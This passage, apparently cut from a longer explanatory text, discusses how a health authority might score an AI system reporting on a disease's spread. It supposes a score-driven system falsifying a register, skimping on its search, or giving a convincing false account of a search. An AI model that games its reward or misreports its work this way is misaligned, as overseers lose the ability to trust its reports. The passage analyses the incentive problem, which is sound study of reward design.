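P's health authority could give the system the same high score for honestly reporting that D was still spreading as for reporting that D had gone. A system that cared mainly about its score would then gain nothing by falsifying the register, but it would also gain nothing by searching the last remote valley for cases. A bonus for thorough searching would help encourage that search, but only if the authority could tell a thorough search from a convincing but false account of one.
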